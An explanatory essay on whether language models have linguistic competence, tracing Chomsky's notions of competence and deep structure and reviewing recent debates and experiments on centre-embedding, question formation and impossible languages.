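# Do Language Models Have Linguistic Competence, and Is Deep Structure a Fair Test of It?

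## What do linguists mean by competence and deep structure?

Linguistic competence is the knowledge of a language that enables a person to speak and understand it. The linguist Noam Chomsky gave the term its technical meaning in 1965 to separate what speakers know from what they say on a given occasion. Language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are computer systems that assign probabilities to text, usually by predicting the next word or piece of a word. They write fluent, mostly grammatical prose in many languages, and linguists disagree about whether this fluency amounts to competence.

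Some argue that language models lack linguistic competence because they lack the deep structure, the internal grammar or the learning biases that linguistic theories ascribe to human speakers. Others reply that these are constructs of particular theories, which many linguists reject, and that the fair test of a model is how well it captures the text people produce. Both sides use terms that Chomsky and his colleagues developed in the 1960s to describe people, and the meanings of some of those terms have changed considerably since.

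### Knowledge of a language and its use

Before Chomsky, most American linguists worked from a corpus, a collection of recorded utterances. They sorted its sounds into phonemes, grouped the phonemes into morphemes (the smallest units with a meaning, such as "un-" and "interest"), and continued up to types of sentence. The philosopher John Searle called this a "verbal botany" in a 1972 essay on the change of outlook in The New York Review of Books. A linguist can list a language's phonemes and, with patience, its morphemes, but can't list all its sentences, because there is no longest sentence. In Chomsky's view, even a corpus the size of the Library of Congress would be a trivially small sample of a language's sentences.

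Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) therefore made the speaker's knowledge, rather than recorded speech, the subject of linguistic theory. He defined competence as "the speaker-hearer's knowledge of his language" and performance as "the actual use of language in concrete situations". Real speech is full of false starts, slips and changes of plan, so he argued that linguists should set these aside and work out the system of rules mastered by an imagined speaker who knows the language perfectly and never gets distracted. Recorded speech remains useful as evidence about that system.

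A grammar in this sense, which Chomsky called a generative grammar, is an explicit set of rules that assigns a structural description to each of infinitely many sentences. The description specifies how the words group into phrases and what role each phrase plays. Chomsky used "generate" in its logical sense, which is closer to "define" than to "produce", and he thought it absurd to read the rules as the steps a speaker goes through when composing a sentence. Speakers don't need to be able to state the rules, since most of their knowledge of them is tacit, and Chomsky warned that people's reports about this knowledge may be wrong.

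The distinction matters for anyone who tests grammar by asking what sounds good, because Chomsky treated acceptability as part of performance and grammaticality as part of competence. One of his examples is a sentence whose subject is "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out". Hardly anyone can understand this at first hearing, but it uses only ordinary rules for relative clauses, and a reader with pencil and paper can work out who recognized whom. Chomsky attributed the difficulty to memory, because a listener has to keep track of two unfinished clauses while processing a third of the same kind. A chain such as "this is the cat that caught the rat that stole the cheese" can grow much longer without the same trouble, because each clause is complete, or nearly so, before the next begins.

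He also denied that any experimental procedure could replace the speaker's intuition as the final standard. A proposed test of grammaticality has to agree with native speakers on the clear cases before anyone should trust it on the unclear ones. Speakers may also need prompting to recognize their own intuitions. "I had a book stolen" has at least three readings: a thief took my book, I hired a thief to take someone's book, or I had nearly succeeded in stealing one. Few people notice all three until somebody supplies the contexts. This standard is hard to apply to a language model because nobody has settled which of its responses should count as its intuitions.

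Chomsky set two goals, the lower of which was to describe a speaker's knowledge correctly. The higher, which he called explanatory adequacy, was to explain how a child arrives at that knowledge when many different grammars fit the same utterances. His answer was that children have innate assumptions about what a human language can be like. He thought covering a large mass of data was no great achievement, because conflicting theories can often cover the same data. Anyone who proposes to judge a language model by its fit to text has to answer this objection.

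The notion of competence drew objections early on. Searle complained that no one had explained precisely in what sense a speaker "knows" the rules, or how a grammarian's rules represent an ability to speak. Lightfoot, introducing a later edition of Chomsky's first book, *Syntactic Structures* (1957), observes that it contains nothing about grammars as mental systems. The psychological interpretation came after the formal machinery, and one can accept either without the other. Usage-based linguists, who explain grammar as patterns learned from use, mostly reject the sharp separation of competence from performance.

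### Building a sentence in two stages

Deep structure belongs to the formal machinery. The 1965 theory derives a sentence in two stages, and the first consists of phrase structure rules, which replace one symbol by others. Here is a tiny grammar of this kind, where S stands for sentence, NP for noun phrase, VP for verb phrase, Aux for auxiliary verb and Det for determiner:

1. S → NP Aux VP
2. VP → V NP
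3. NP → Det N
4. Det → the; N → nurse, doctor; Aux → will; V → call

Starting from S and replacing symbols until only words remain, one gets:

```
S
NP    Aux   VP                 (rule 1)
NP    Aux   V     NP           (rule 2)
Det N Aux   V     Det N        (rule 3, twice)
the nurse will call the doctor (rule 4)
```

The record of these steps is a tree, which brackets can show on one line: [S [NP the nurse] will [VP call [NP the doctor]]]. Chomsky defined grammatical relations by position in this tree. The subject is the noun phrase directly under S, here "the nurse", and the direct object is the noun phrase directly under VP, so no rule has to mention subjects. The full theory adds a lexicon that lists, for instance, which verbs take human objects, to rule out strings like "boy may frighten the sincerity". It also lets S reappear inside other phrases, so sentences can contain other sentences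 without limit, which makes the number of possible sentences infinite.

The second stage consists of transformations, rules that turn one tree into another by moving, adding or deleting parts. The passive is the standard case. "The doctor will be called by the nurse" describes the same event as the active sentence, with the same caller and the same person called, but phrase structure rules alone would give the two sentences unrelated trees. In the 1965 version the passive starts from almost the same underlying form as the active, plus a marker:

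```
the nurse – will – call – the doctor – by – PASSIVE
the doctor – will – call – by – the nurse
the doctor – will – be called – by – the nurse
```

The transformation applies to any structure that divides up like the top line. It puts the first noun phrase in the place of the marker and moves the second to the front; the verb then takes its passive form. The top line, with its tree, is the deep structure, and the tree of the finished sentence is the surface structure. In the 1965 theory the deep structure determines what the sentence means and the surface structure determines how it sounds. (Accounts for a general audience, Searle's included, usually say that active and passive share one deep structure. Because of the marker, that is very slightly too strong.)

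Chomsky supported deep structure with arguments like the following. "John decided on the boat" can mean that he chose the boat or that he was aboard when he made up his mind, but "The boat was decided on by John" can only mean that he chose it. On Chomsky's analysis, "on the boat" belongs closely with the verb in the first meaning, and the passive rule can apply to the noun phrase inside it. In the second meaning, it is an adverbial of place, attached further out, after the passive marker, where the rule cannot apply. The way the rule works therefore explains why the passive lacks the second meaning, and the grammar needs no special statement to exclude it.

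### Easy to please, eager to please

The best-known pair of examples in this literature is "John is easy to please" and "John is eager to please". Both consist of a name, "is", an adjective and an infinitive, but John is the one being pleased in the first sentence and the one doing the pleasing in the second. Searle points to a grammatical sign of this difference, which is that English has "John's eagerness to please" but not "John's easiness to please". Similarly, "It is easy to please John" is a good paraphrase of the first sentence, but "It is eager to please John" is not a paraphrase of the second.

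A transformational grammar gives the two sentences different deep structures. Simplified, they are:

```
[someone please John] is easy
John is eager [John please someone]
```

In the case of "easy", "John" starts out as the object of "please", and a transformation moves it to the front of the whole sentence. In the case of "eager", "John" is there twice, once as the one who is eager and once as the one who pleases, and a transformation deletes the repetition. The unspecified "someone" drops out of both. Two different trees have ended up as nearly identical strings of words. (Sentences such as "John promised Mary to leave", where the listener has to work out who leaves, raise a related problem.)

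There are two claims here, and the difference between them matters for what follows. Any speaker of English can confirm that John gets pleased in one sentence and does the pleasing in the other. The claim that a transformation moved "John" from an underlying object position is a theory of that fact, and the theory changed. *Getting 'tough' with Wh- Movement* (Jones, 1983) discusses a 1977 analysis in which Chomsky derived "John is easy to please" with the same movement rule that forms questions beginning with "who" or "what". Chomsky had already revised that analysis in 1981, though speakers still understood the sentence in the same way.

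### What became of deep structure

The 1965 theory made deep structure the sole basis of meaning. Almost at once, critics took that idea further than Chomsky had, arguing that if deep structure determines meaning, it might as well be a representation of meaning. George Lakoff, James McCawley, Paul Postal and John Ross developed this into generative semantics, in which the derivation starts from something like a logical formula. "Kill", for instance, came from "cause to become not alive". This made a separate syntactic level between meaning and surface form unnecessary. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that "kill" and "cause to die" behave differently. One can cause a man to die on Wednesday by poisoning him three weeks earlier, but one cannot kill him on Wednesday that way.

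The passive was also a problem for the 1965 theory, which requires the passive rule to leave meaning unchanged. "Everyone in the room knows two languages" readily allows a different pair of languages for each person, but "Two languages are known by everyone in the room" suggests the same two for all. In *Deep Structure, Surface Structure and Semantic Interpretation*, written a few years after *Aspects*, Chomsky departed from both his earlier theory and what he called the more "semantically-based" grammar of his opponents. He proposed that deep structure still determines relations such as subject and object, but that surface structure helps determine the scope of words like "everyone" and "two", among other things. The dispute with his opponents was bitter enough that historians call it the linguistics wars. Searle, writing in the middle of it, thought that Chomsky had become a minority in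 the movement he founded. Generative semantics then declined during the 1970s, and Lakoff went on to help found cognitive linguistics.

In Chomsky's theory of the 1980s, known as government and binding, a narrower version of deep structure survived under the name D-structure. At this level, each phrase stands in the position where it receives its role from a verb or adjective, such as the one who pleases or the one pleased. One very general rule of movement replaced the separate transformations for passives, questions and so on. Another level, logical form, took over from deep structure in determining much of a sentence's meaning.

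In the 1990s Chomsky's Minimalist Program eliminated D-structure as a level. An operation called Merge builds structure step by step, combining two items into a unit, then combining that unit with another item, and so on. Movement happens during this process, so there is never a complete underlying tree before transformations apply. *More Aspects of Aspects*, a commentary in Inference on Chomsky's 1965 book, says that for syntax in the current theory "hierarchy is all" and word order plays no part. In 1965 Chomsky had considered but rejected rules that build unordered sets, writing that the evidence was "overwhelmingly in favor of" rules that put elements in order.

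Several major theories of grammar never used transformations. Lexical-Functional Grammar gives a sentence two descriptions, one of its phrases and one of its subjects and objects, and handles the passive by giving the verb a second dictionary entry that links the roles differently. In Head-Driven Phrase Structure Grammar, the entry for "easy" specifies an infinitive with a gap in it and identifies the gap with the subject, so nothing has to move. Combinatory Categorial Grammar builds the sentence and its meaning together from rich word categories. Dependency grammars link words directly to each other, without phrases, and construction grammars, which are close to usage-based linguistics, treat grammar as learned pairings of form and meaning. All of these theories can describe the difference between "easy" and "eager" without a deep structure in the 1965 sense.

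### Four things people now call deep structure

The phrase outlived the theory, and in arguments about language models it can refer to any of four things.

- The technical level of 1965: a tree that phrase structure rules build, that transformations convert into a surface structure, and that fixes the meaning. Someone who faults a model for lacking this is holding it to a standard that Chomsky himself has withdrawn for people.
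- Hierarchical structure, the grouping of words into phrases within phrases. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" the verb is plural because of "keys", though "cabinet" is nearer. Nearly every theory recognises some such grouping (dependency grammars express it with links). Oddly, it was never what set deep structure apart: Chomsky allowed that a labelled bracketing of the words might do perfectly well as an account of *surface* structure.
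- Relations that word order does not show, such as who pleases whom when John is easy to please. Rival theories mostly agree on what these relations are and disagree about how a grammar should derive them.
- An internal mental grammar: a system in the speaker's head that explains what the speaker can say and understand. This is a claim about where grammar is and what it does. It is compatible with any of the theories above that their proponents offer as psychology, with or without transformations.

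Evidence about one of these is not evidence about the others. A model that correctly chooses a plural verb after "the keys to the cabinet" has shown some sensitivity to hierarchy, or to something that correlates with it, but this does not show that it can also work out who is pleasing whom. A model could do both without containing anything a linguist would call a grammar. It could also conceivably have a grammar and fail to use it on a particular occasion, which is the distinction between competence and performance applied to a machine.

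### How a language model assigns probabilities

The design of a language model uses none of these terms. Engineers first split a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps a hundred thousand. They feed the tokens to a neural network, today nearly always a transformer, in which the representation of each token draws on the tokens before it. (The name has no connection with Chomsky's transformations.) At each position, the network estimates the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The training program then adjusts the network's parameters, which are its numerical settings, so that the actual next token would have received a slightly higher probability. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nobody tells the network what a noun phrase is or marks the subject of a sentence, so any grammar in the finished model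 must have formed in the parameters during training.

To get the probability of a whole sentence, one multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the tokens before it:

P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

These products quickly become tiny, so researchers usually work with surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability. Suppose that after "The nurse will call the" a model gives "doctor" a probability of one in four and "sincerity" one in a million. With logarithms to base 2, the surprisal of "doctor" is 2 bits and that of "sincerity" is about 20. A sentence's surprisal is the sum of its tokens' surprisals, and training reduces the average surprisal per token.

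A sentence's raw probability is a poor measure of its grammaticality, because length and rare words lower the probability even when the grammar is fine. A ten-token sentence in which every token has a probability of one in four has a probability of about one in a million. Chomsky made a related point in 1957 with "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical although no one had any reason to say it. Researchers who use probabilities to test grammaticality therefore have to compare sentences that match in nearly everything else.

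A network with only this training is a base model, which continues the text it is given. If asked whether a sentence is grammatical, it may answer, or it may produce more questions of the same sort, because lists of questions are common in its training text. To make an assistant, developers train the base model further on examples of instructions with good responses. They then usually use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, people or automatic checks score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The result is an instruction-tuned model, the kind most people use.

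A base model's probabilities estimate which text is likely to occur. After tuning, they also reflect what the model's developers rewarded, so a low probability may only show that a sentence would be an odd thing for an assistant to write. But a tuned model will answer a question about grammar in words, which a base model does unreliably. Many companies offer only the tuned version of their best models and do not disclose the full probabilities, so experiments that need these probabilities tend to use models whose parameters are public.

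## Why do some linguists say that language models have no linguistic competence?

Much of the case against the linguistic competence of language models comes from generative linguists, several of whom were responding to one manuscript, *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2023). In it, the psychologist Steven Piantadosi argued that the models' success undermines virtually every strong claim that language is innate. He also argued that the models implement genuine theories of language, with representations of syntax and meaning.

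The replies contain two claims that are easy to confuse. One is that a language model is a poor theory of human language, because it doesn't explain how children learn to speak or why human languages resemble each other. The other is that a language model has no linguistic competence. Neither claim implies the other, since a Finnish speaker has competence in Finnish without being a theory of it, and a printed grammar can be an excellent theory of Finnish without having any competence.

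The critics' favourite comparisons are about whether language models explain human language. Kodner, Payne and Heinz, in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, say that language models are as relevant to human language as aeroplanes are to the flight of birds. They add that a scientific theory has to give explanations people can interpret, and that nobody can judge whether a model rivals human ability without a separate theory of that ability. Futrell and Mahowald (2025), in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*, a defence of using the models in linguistics, consider a similar objection, that submarine engineering teaches an ichthyologist little about fish. These objections may be right, but a model could have linguistic competence without explaining human language, just as an aeroplane flies without explaining how birds do.

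The linguist Roni Katzir (2026), in *Linguistics, LLMs, and the inference to the best explanation*, also distinguishes two views. On what he calls the LLM theory, the model itself is the theory of human language. On the proxy view, the model stands in for a theory that nobody has written down yet, such as one with very few innate biases. Katzir rejects the LLM theory outright. He finds the proxy view potentially interesting, but wants to know which theory its supporters have in mind and sees no challenge to linguistics from it so far.

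### Mistakes of knowledge and mistakes of use

Katzir has pressed three main arguments since 2023, and the one closest to the word "competence" concerns errors. He uses centre-embedding, the construction that Chomsky explained by limits of memory. Katzir's example stacks three clauses inside a fourth:

```
the mouse [the cat [the dog [the bee stung] bit] chased] ran
```

The bee stung the dog, the dog bit the cat, the cat chased the mouse, and the mouse ran. As with Chomsky's example, extra time helps, so the difficulty can't come from not knowing how relative clauses work. Agreement errors are similar. In another of Katzir's sentences, the plurals "horses", "spots" and "apples" come between the subject, a little duck, and its verb, "is jumping". The plurals may lead someone to say "are", but the same person will often correct it on rereading. Katzir argues that the best explanation of such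 behaviour separates what people know from what they manage to do with it.

He holds that nothing in a language model corresponds to this gap. He sees no evidence that models have difficulty with centre-embedding, and he calls the errors they do make "competence errors". In his view, no overloaded memory comes between a model's knowledge and its output, so a wrong output means that the model has learned the wrong thing, and extra time shouldn't help.

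Some later evidence doesn't fit this well. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested models on 360 centre-embedded sentences, such as "The cat that the dog that the mouse feared chased meowed", with 9,720 comprehension questions. A reader who ignores the syntax can still guess who chased whom, because dogs chase cats. The test therefore pairs plausible sentences with implausible ones, where such guesses are wrong. Accuracy fell as the embedding became more complex. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, were more accurate, but their steps still showed them choosing the plausible reading over the one the syntax requires, or refusing to report an implausible relation.

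Centre-embedding was hard for at least some models of 2025, and working through the sentence helped. In people, linguists usually take that pattern as evidence that performance is obscuring competence. It's weaker evidence here, because a reasoning model has had additional training, which may have increased its competence. A cleaner test would give one model different amounts of time to work through the same sentences.

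Even if Katzir is right about the errors, it isn't clear that they show that language models lack competence. A system whose errors are all competence errors still has a competence, though it is faulty and relates to behaviour differently from ours. These differences are a good objection to the LLM theory, but they give much less support to the claim that language models have no competence.

### Correct and probable

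Katzir's second argument is that speakers distinguish what is correct from what is likely, whereas a language model outputs only probabilities. He gives an example of each combination:

| Sentence | Correct? | Probable? |
|---|---|---|
| Kim danced | yes | yes |
| The lettuce the cabbage saw absconded | yes | no |
| The key to the cabinets were missing | no | yes |
| The a dog saw | no | no |

People produce sentences like the one about the key fairly often, and rarely have reason to say that a lettuce absconded. Yet English speakers, on reflection, accept the sentence about the lettuce and reject the one about the key. Katzir thinks this distinction between what is common and what is correct is fundamental to human thought, in art, morality and science as well as in language. He worries about the models' role in society because they lack it.

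A base model gives one number where a speaker seems to have two judgments, but grammaticality may still be one of the many things that affect that number, even though the model gives no separate score for it. Experimenters would have to test whether they can isolate its effect by comparing well-matched sentences.

### Can a model of strings contain a grammar?

Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are not about natural language*, object to language models as a class. They hold that human language is a computation in the mind that recursively builds hierarchical structures, which determine meaning, and that speech and writing are only its external, "flattened" form. Because language models are probabilistic models of those flattened strings, they argue, such models form no structures that determine meaning and never can in their current probabilistic form. Bolhuis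 and colleagues trace this kind of modelling back to 1913, when the mathematician Andrei Markov analysed the alternation of vowels and consonants in Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*.

A Markov model predicts each item from a fixed number of items before it. A model that uses three words would predict the word after "the keys to the old cabinet" from "the old cabinet" alone, which doesn't show that the verb should be plural. A wider window helps, but a long enough phrase will still put "keys" outside it. In 1957 Chomsky used limitations of this kind to argue, correctly, that such models could not be grammars of English.

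Futrell and Mahowald (2026) call the extension of this argument to transformers the "String Statistics Strawman" in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, their reply to Bolhuis and some two dozen other commentators. As they reconstruct it, the argument is that language is a generative system with structural representations, that language models learn the statistics of strings as Markov models did, and that such statistics are known to be insufficient. The critics conclude that language models don't model language. Futrell and Mahowald answer that a system trained on strings can represent more than strings. Children also receive a stream of sound without being given syntactic trees.

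Nor does a system have to choose between being probabilistic and being recursive. Here is a small grammar that is both, with the probability of each rule on the right:

```
S  → NP will VP     1.0
NP → the nurse      0.5
NP → the doctor     0.5
VP → call NP        0.9
VP → say S          0.1
```

The last rule puts a sentence inside a verb phrase, so the grammar allows infinitely many sentences, each with a tree. It also gives every sentence a probability, the product of the probabilities of the rules used. Linguists call this kind of grammar a probabilistic context-free grammar. For "the nurse will call the doctor" the probability is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. For "the nurse will say the doctor will call the nurse" it is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.011. The sentences and their probabilities alone are string statistics, even though a hierarchical grammar generated them. Methods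 exist for learning such hidden structure from strings alone.

This refutes the inference, but it leaves open whether any actual language model contains a grammar. Futrell and Mahowald make the same point. Based on behavioural tests, probes and interventions on internal activations, they think the models do represent hierarchical structure, but they concede that the parses can be wrong and don't always generalize as people's do. Bolhuis and colleagues report no examination of a model's internals, which one would want before accepting that it forms no such structures. Their point about meaning is harder to answer with an example like the one above, because the toy grammar assigns trees but no meanings.

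### Simplicity and the biases of children

Katzir's third argument is about learning. Many grammars fit what a child has heard, and children settle on particular ones. Katzir compares the child with a scientist, who looks for the best explanation of the data and doesn't just try to approximate them. He states the criterion as a formula: choose the hypothesis H that minimizes

|H| + |D:H|

Here |H| is the length of the hypothesis in some fixed notation, and |D:H| is the length of the data when encoded using that hypothesis. If the hypothesis assigns probabilities, the best code gives each item a length equal to its surprisal, so |D:H| is the total surprisal of the data. Training a language model reduces this quantity. According to Katzir, the models "miss half the picture" because training neglects |H|.

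Katzir illustrates this with a puzzle that uses strings such as aabbbccddd, abbcdd, abcd and aaaabccccd. In each string, there are as many a's as c's and as many b's as d's. A hypothesis that merely lists the strings makes the encoded data very short, but the hypothesis gets longer with every new string. "Any letters in any order" is a very short hypothesis, but it makes the encoded data long. The counting rule keeps the combined length of the hypothesis and the encoded data short. ChatGPT failed to find this rule when Katzir tried the puzzle in 2023. That result is too old to tell us much about current models, but Katzir argued that the training objective makes such failures unsurprising, and he cites experiments in which networks trained to minimize both lengths together generalized better.

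A learner can still be biased towards simple solutions when its training objective has no term for simplicity. Futrell and Mahowald point out that, in practice, the hard limits on what a large network could represent matter less than the soft constraints on what it tends to learn within those limits, which surprised theorists of statistical learning too. The soft constraints come from the architecture and the training procedure, and some may well play part of the role that Katzir assigns to |H|.

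Katzir also gives linguistic examples. English allows "the book that Mary bought and John read", with a gap in both halves, but not "the book that Mary bought and John read the letter", with a gap in only one. Children arrive at this restriction even though decisive examples must be rare in what they hear, while some models trained on far more language than any child encounters got it wrong. Katzir says that humans are born with a "programming language" for grammars and that the models have a different one. The human one treats phrases as units, for example, so English speakers can say "Talk to Kim, John will", which moves a whole phrase to the front, but not "Talk to, John will Kim".

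### Forming a question

The most famous argument for such biases concerns questions in English. A child who hears "The dog is hungry" and "Is the dog hungry?" might conclude either of two things:

- Move the first "is" in the sentence to the front. This rule is linear, because it depends only on the order of the words.
- Move the "is" of the main clause to the front. This rule is hierarchical, because one has to know which words form the subject and which clause contains which.

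Both give the right result for the hungry dog. They differ for "The dog that is barking is hungry", where the first "is" belongs to the relative clause:

```
linear:         is the dog that barking is hungry
hierarchical:   is the dog that is barking hungry
```

Chomsky argued that children seldom or never hear the examples that would decide between the rules, but use the hierarchical one anyway. According to this argument, known as the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, something in the child must therefore determine which rule they use. In a very strong version of it, Bolhuis and colleagues claim that children can build syntactic structures without any relevant input and cannot acquire patterns based on linear order.

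Neural networks can be used to test part of this, because an experimenter can control exactly what input they receive. Futrell and Mahowald summarize the best-known results. McCoy and colleagues (2018) trained recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sentence one word at a time, to turn statements into questions, and the networks learned a linear shortcut. Yedetore and colleagues (2023) likewise reported that networks trained on about as much language as a child hears had failures in forming questions. If Chomsky's argument is correct, we would expect such results from a learner without the right bias.

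Ahuja and colleagues (2025) then trained models on the same data as McCoy's group, but with a more realistic training objective, and the models learned the hierarchical rule. Futrell and Mahowald connect this result with Bayesian accounts of indirect evidence. Roughly, on these accounts, a learner compares whole grammars on all the sentences it has seen, including those that aren't questions. A grammar with phrases explains the rest of English more simply, and once the learner has adopted phrases for that reason, it needs to add very little to get the hierarchical question rule.

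Architecture and training data also affect which rule a model learns. Kodner and colleagues cite an experiment by Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020) with a small dataset that fitted a linear and a hierarchical rule equally well. Transformers and recurrent networks with attention learned the hierarchical rule, while recurrent networks without attention learned the linear one. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) found that centre-embedded sentences in the training data make a language model more likely to learn hierarchical rules. These sentences put an extra noun between a subject and its verb, at varying distances, so the few words before the verb are a poor guide to its form. To predict the form well, the model has to track which subject goes with which verb.

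These results count against the claim that only a learner with an innate grammar could reach the hierarchical rule. They don't refute the weaker, more defensible claim that a learner needs some bias, since the networks that succeeded did have biases, apparently stronger or better ones than the networks that failed. Kodner and colleagues argue against Piantadosi that not knowing of a bias isn't evidence that there is none. Whether the bias has to be about language remains in dispute. Attention mechanisms and next-word prediction aren't grammars, and engineers also use attention mechanisms for images.

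### How much text a child hears

Success on a designed dataset also doesn't show that a network could learn from a child's experience, and language models train on far more language than a child hears. By Kodner and colleagues' figures, children hear at most about ten million tokens a year. Google's BERT, from 2018, trained on 3.3 billion tokens, and OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, trained on 300 billion. A child would need 330 years to hear as many tokens as BERT trained on, and 30,000 years to match GPT-3. Each trillion tokens in a current model's training data would take a child another 100,000 years to hear.

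Kodner and colleagues support the comparison with learning theory, where a learning problem specifies a set C of concepts (here, languages) and, for each concept c, the kinds of data from which a learner should be able to identify it. An algorithm learns C if, for every c in C, it outputs approximately c when given any permitted body of data for c. One can enlarge C, permit more varied data or reduce the resources, but not all at once. Theorists have proved in many versions that no algorithm learns every computable language from arbitrary data with a feasible amount of data and time. Piantadosi had cited a proof that an ideal learner can acquire any computable language, but that learner needs restricted data and performs calculations that no computer can carry out.

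It follows that anything that learns a language from a child-sized sample has a restricted or strongly biased set of hypotheses. Kodner and colleagues ask what such restrictions could be "if not some form of the Universal Grammar", Chomsky's term for the innate endowment. But the theorem only requires restrictions of some kind, which could be categorical or a matter of degree, and may or may not have evolved for language. Futrell and Mahowald accept that learners need biases, but think these can be softer and more general than generative linguists assumed. They also allow that some may be innate and specific to language.

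Bolhuis and colleagues add that children pass through stages in which they use structures absent from adult speech, and that training a model is nothing like this. They also compare the brain's 20 watts with the 70 megawatts that one company's data centre needed, which is 3.5 million times as much. These points count against models as accounts of how children learn, but they have little bearing on whether a trained model has competence, since a person can know Finnish even if it took them forty years to learn.

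The amount of training data can also vary. Researchers now train small models on corpora much closer to a child's experience, often on BabyLM, a collection of text compiled for this purpose. Kodner and colleagues were sceptical of the early results because networks are good at passing grammar tests by using accidental cues in the test sentences. They also doubted that the field would take much interest in using less data, since it had progressed by using more.

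### Languages no human could learn

If children have strong biases, there should be languages they can't acquire. Linguists call these impossible languages, and the usual examples have rules that count words, such as always putting the negation after the third word. Chomsky and two co-authors wrote in 2023 that language models are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". The argument is that if models learn both kinds of language equally well, they can't explain why human languages are the way they are.

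Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, noted that this claim came with very little experimental evidence, and set out to test it. They took the BabyLM text and altered every sentence by a rule. These are simplified examples:

```
English                        he cleans his very messy bookshelf
even words, then odd words     he his messy cleans very bookshelf
full reversal                  bookshelf messy very his cleans he
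marker after verb (control)    he clean S his very messy bookshelf
marker four words later        he clean his very messy bookshelf S
```

The S in the last two lines marks a singular verb. Other versions shuffled words within short windows or across the whole sentence, either at random or in an order that depended on the sentence's length. The team trained GPT-2 small, a model with a little over 100 million parameters, from scratch five times on each language. They measured perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average surprisal per token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

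The random shuffles had the highest perplexity, followed by the fixed shuffles of whole sentences and then the local shuffles, and ordinary English had the lowest. The reversed languages and those with displaced markers differed little from their controls. In a finer test of the markers alone, GPT-2 predicted them better when they came directly after the verb than when it had to count four words or tokens, though it did learn to count. Kallini and colleagues attribute the pattern to information locality, the tendency of words that predict each other to be close together. They think the training objective suits this property, which English has.

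According to Bolhuis and colleagues, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers objected that the worst results came from randomly shuffled text, which has no structure and so is not a language at all, possible or impossible. For the languages that did have structure, he found the differences minimal or absent, and thought computational complexity alone could explain them. Futrell and Mahowald, who took part in the original study, reply that every altered language was harder than English. Both descriptions of the data seem fair, because the direction was consistent but the effect was small for the languages linguists care most about.

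The linguist Tim Hunter raised another objection, which Kallini and Potts (2025) cite with interest in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*. He pointed out that the experiment never compares a counting rule with a rule based on phrases. In the control language the marker stands right next to the verb, so a learner with no notion of a phrase would produce the same result if it simply learned short-distance rules more easily. A fairer test would compare the rule "four words later" with one like "after the object, however long it is". Hunter has proposed pairs of languages for such a test.

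In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) repeated the basic method with nine languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian, and six altered versions of each. Of the 54 comparisons, 28 favoured the real language, close to the 27 expected by chance (p = 0.892). Swapping neighbouring words made learning harder in eight of the nine languages, but full reversal did so in only two. The real languages also didn't cluster together, as Russian and Italian had higher perplexities than every impossible variant of the other seven languages.

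This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to infer the limits of human language from a model's learning curve. However, the count treats small and large gaps alike, and one alteration only swapped the first and third tokens of each sentence, which leaves most of a long sentence intact. Ziv and colleagues also note that they split text into tokens differently and used different training settings from the earlier study, which might explain the disagreement. They reply that a method this sensitive to settings would be weak evidence about cognition. That seems right, but it also applies to their own null result.

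There is also a mathematical reason to expect small differences. The lowest average surprisal that any predictor can reach on a language is its entropy. Suppose an alteration is reversible, so that each English sentence corresponds to exactly one altered sentence of the same length. The altered sentence then occurs exactly as often as the original did, and the entropy stays the same:

H(altered language) = H(English)

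A perfect predictor would therefore have the same perplexity on backwards English as on English. Any gap reflects the limitations of a particular learner and should shrink as learners improve. Random shuffling is different because it adds uncertainty that no learner can remove. Bolhuis and colleagues report that Luo and colleagues (2024) found language models doing equally well on scientific text written forwards and backwards, which is not very surprising given that a perfect predictor would too.

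The newest results fit this expectation. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, compared GPT-2 with larger models from two open families, Meta's Llama 3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The table gives the percentage by which perplexity on the altered language exceeded that on its control:

| Alteration | GPT-2 | Llama, 3 billion parameters | Qwen, 0.5 billion | Qwen, 14 billion |
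|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shuffle of whole sentence | 58.3 | 36.6 | 21.8 | 17.0 |
| Partial reversal | 9.9 | 6.9 | 5.5 | 2.9 |
| Marker four words later | 32.9 | 13.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Random shuffle | 83.9 | 91.8 | 33.6 | 39.3 |

Within each family, the gap for the random shuffle grew with model size, while the gap for the reversible alterations mostly shrank. Jia and colleagues conclude that large models master impossible languages, and that Chomsky's side was closer to the truth than the GPT-2 experiments suggested. But a gap of 17 percent for the fixed shuffle is hardly mastery. More importantly, they fine-tuned the larger models, which were already trained on enormous amounts of normal text. Such a model may only need to learn how the new language scrambles one it has already learned, whereas a child growing up with an impossible language would have no earlier language to build on.

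In *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, Wang and Ma (2026) trained small models on reversed English and on a rule that places the negation according to whether the number of words is odd or even. GPT-2 had much more trouble with reversed English than with normal English, contrary to what Ziv and colleagues found. An older type of recurrent network showed hardly any difference. The study ran each condition only once, so its results don't settle much.

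There is less evidence about humans than the argument suggests. Nobody can raise children on an impossible language, so the claim that they would fail to learn one is an inference from the languages that exist and the errors children don't make. Both camps cite a study by Musso and colleagues (2003), who taught people real Italian rules and invented rules based on counting words. Futrell and Mahowald note that the subjects learned the impossible Italian about as accurately and as fast as the real one. Bolhuis and colleagues cite the study for its brain scans, in which a network that includes Broca's area, a region long associated with grammar, responded differently to the impossible rules. So people can evidently learn such rules, but perhaps not in the way they learn a language.

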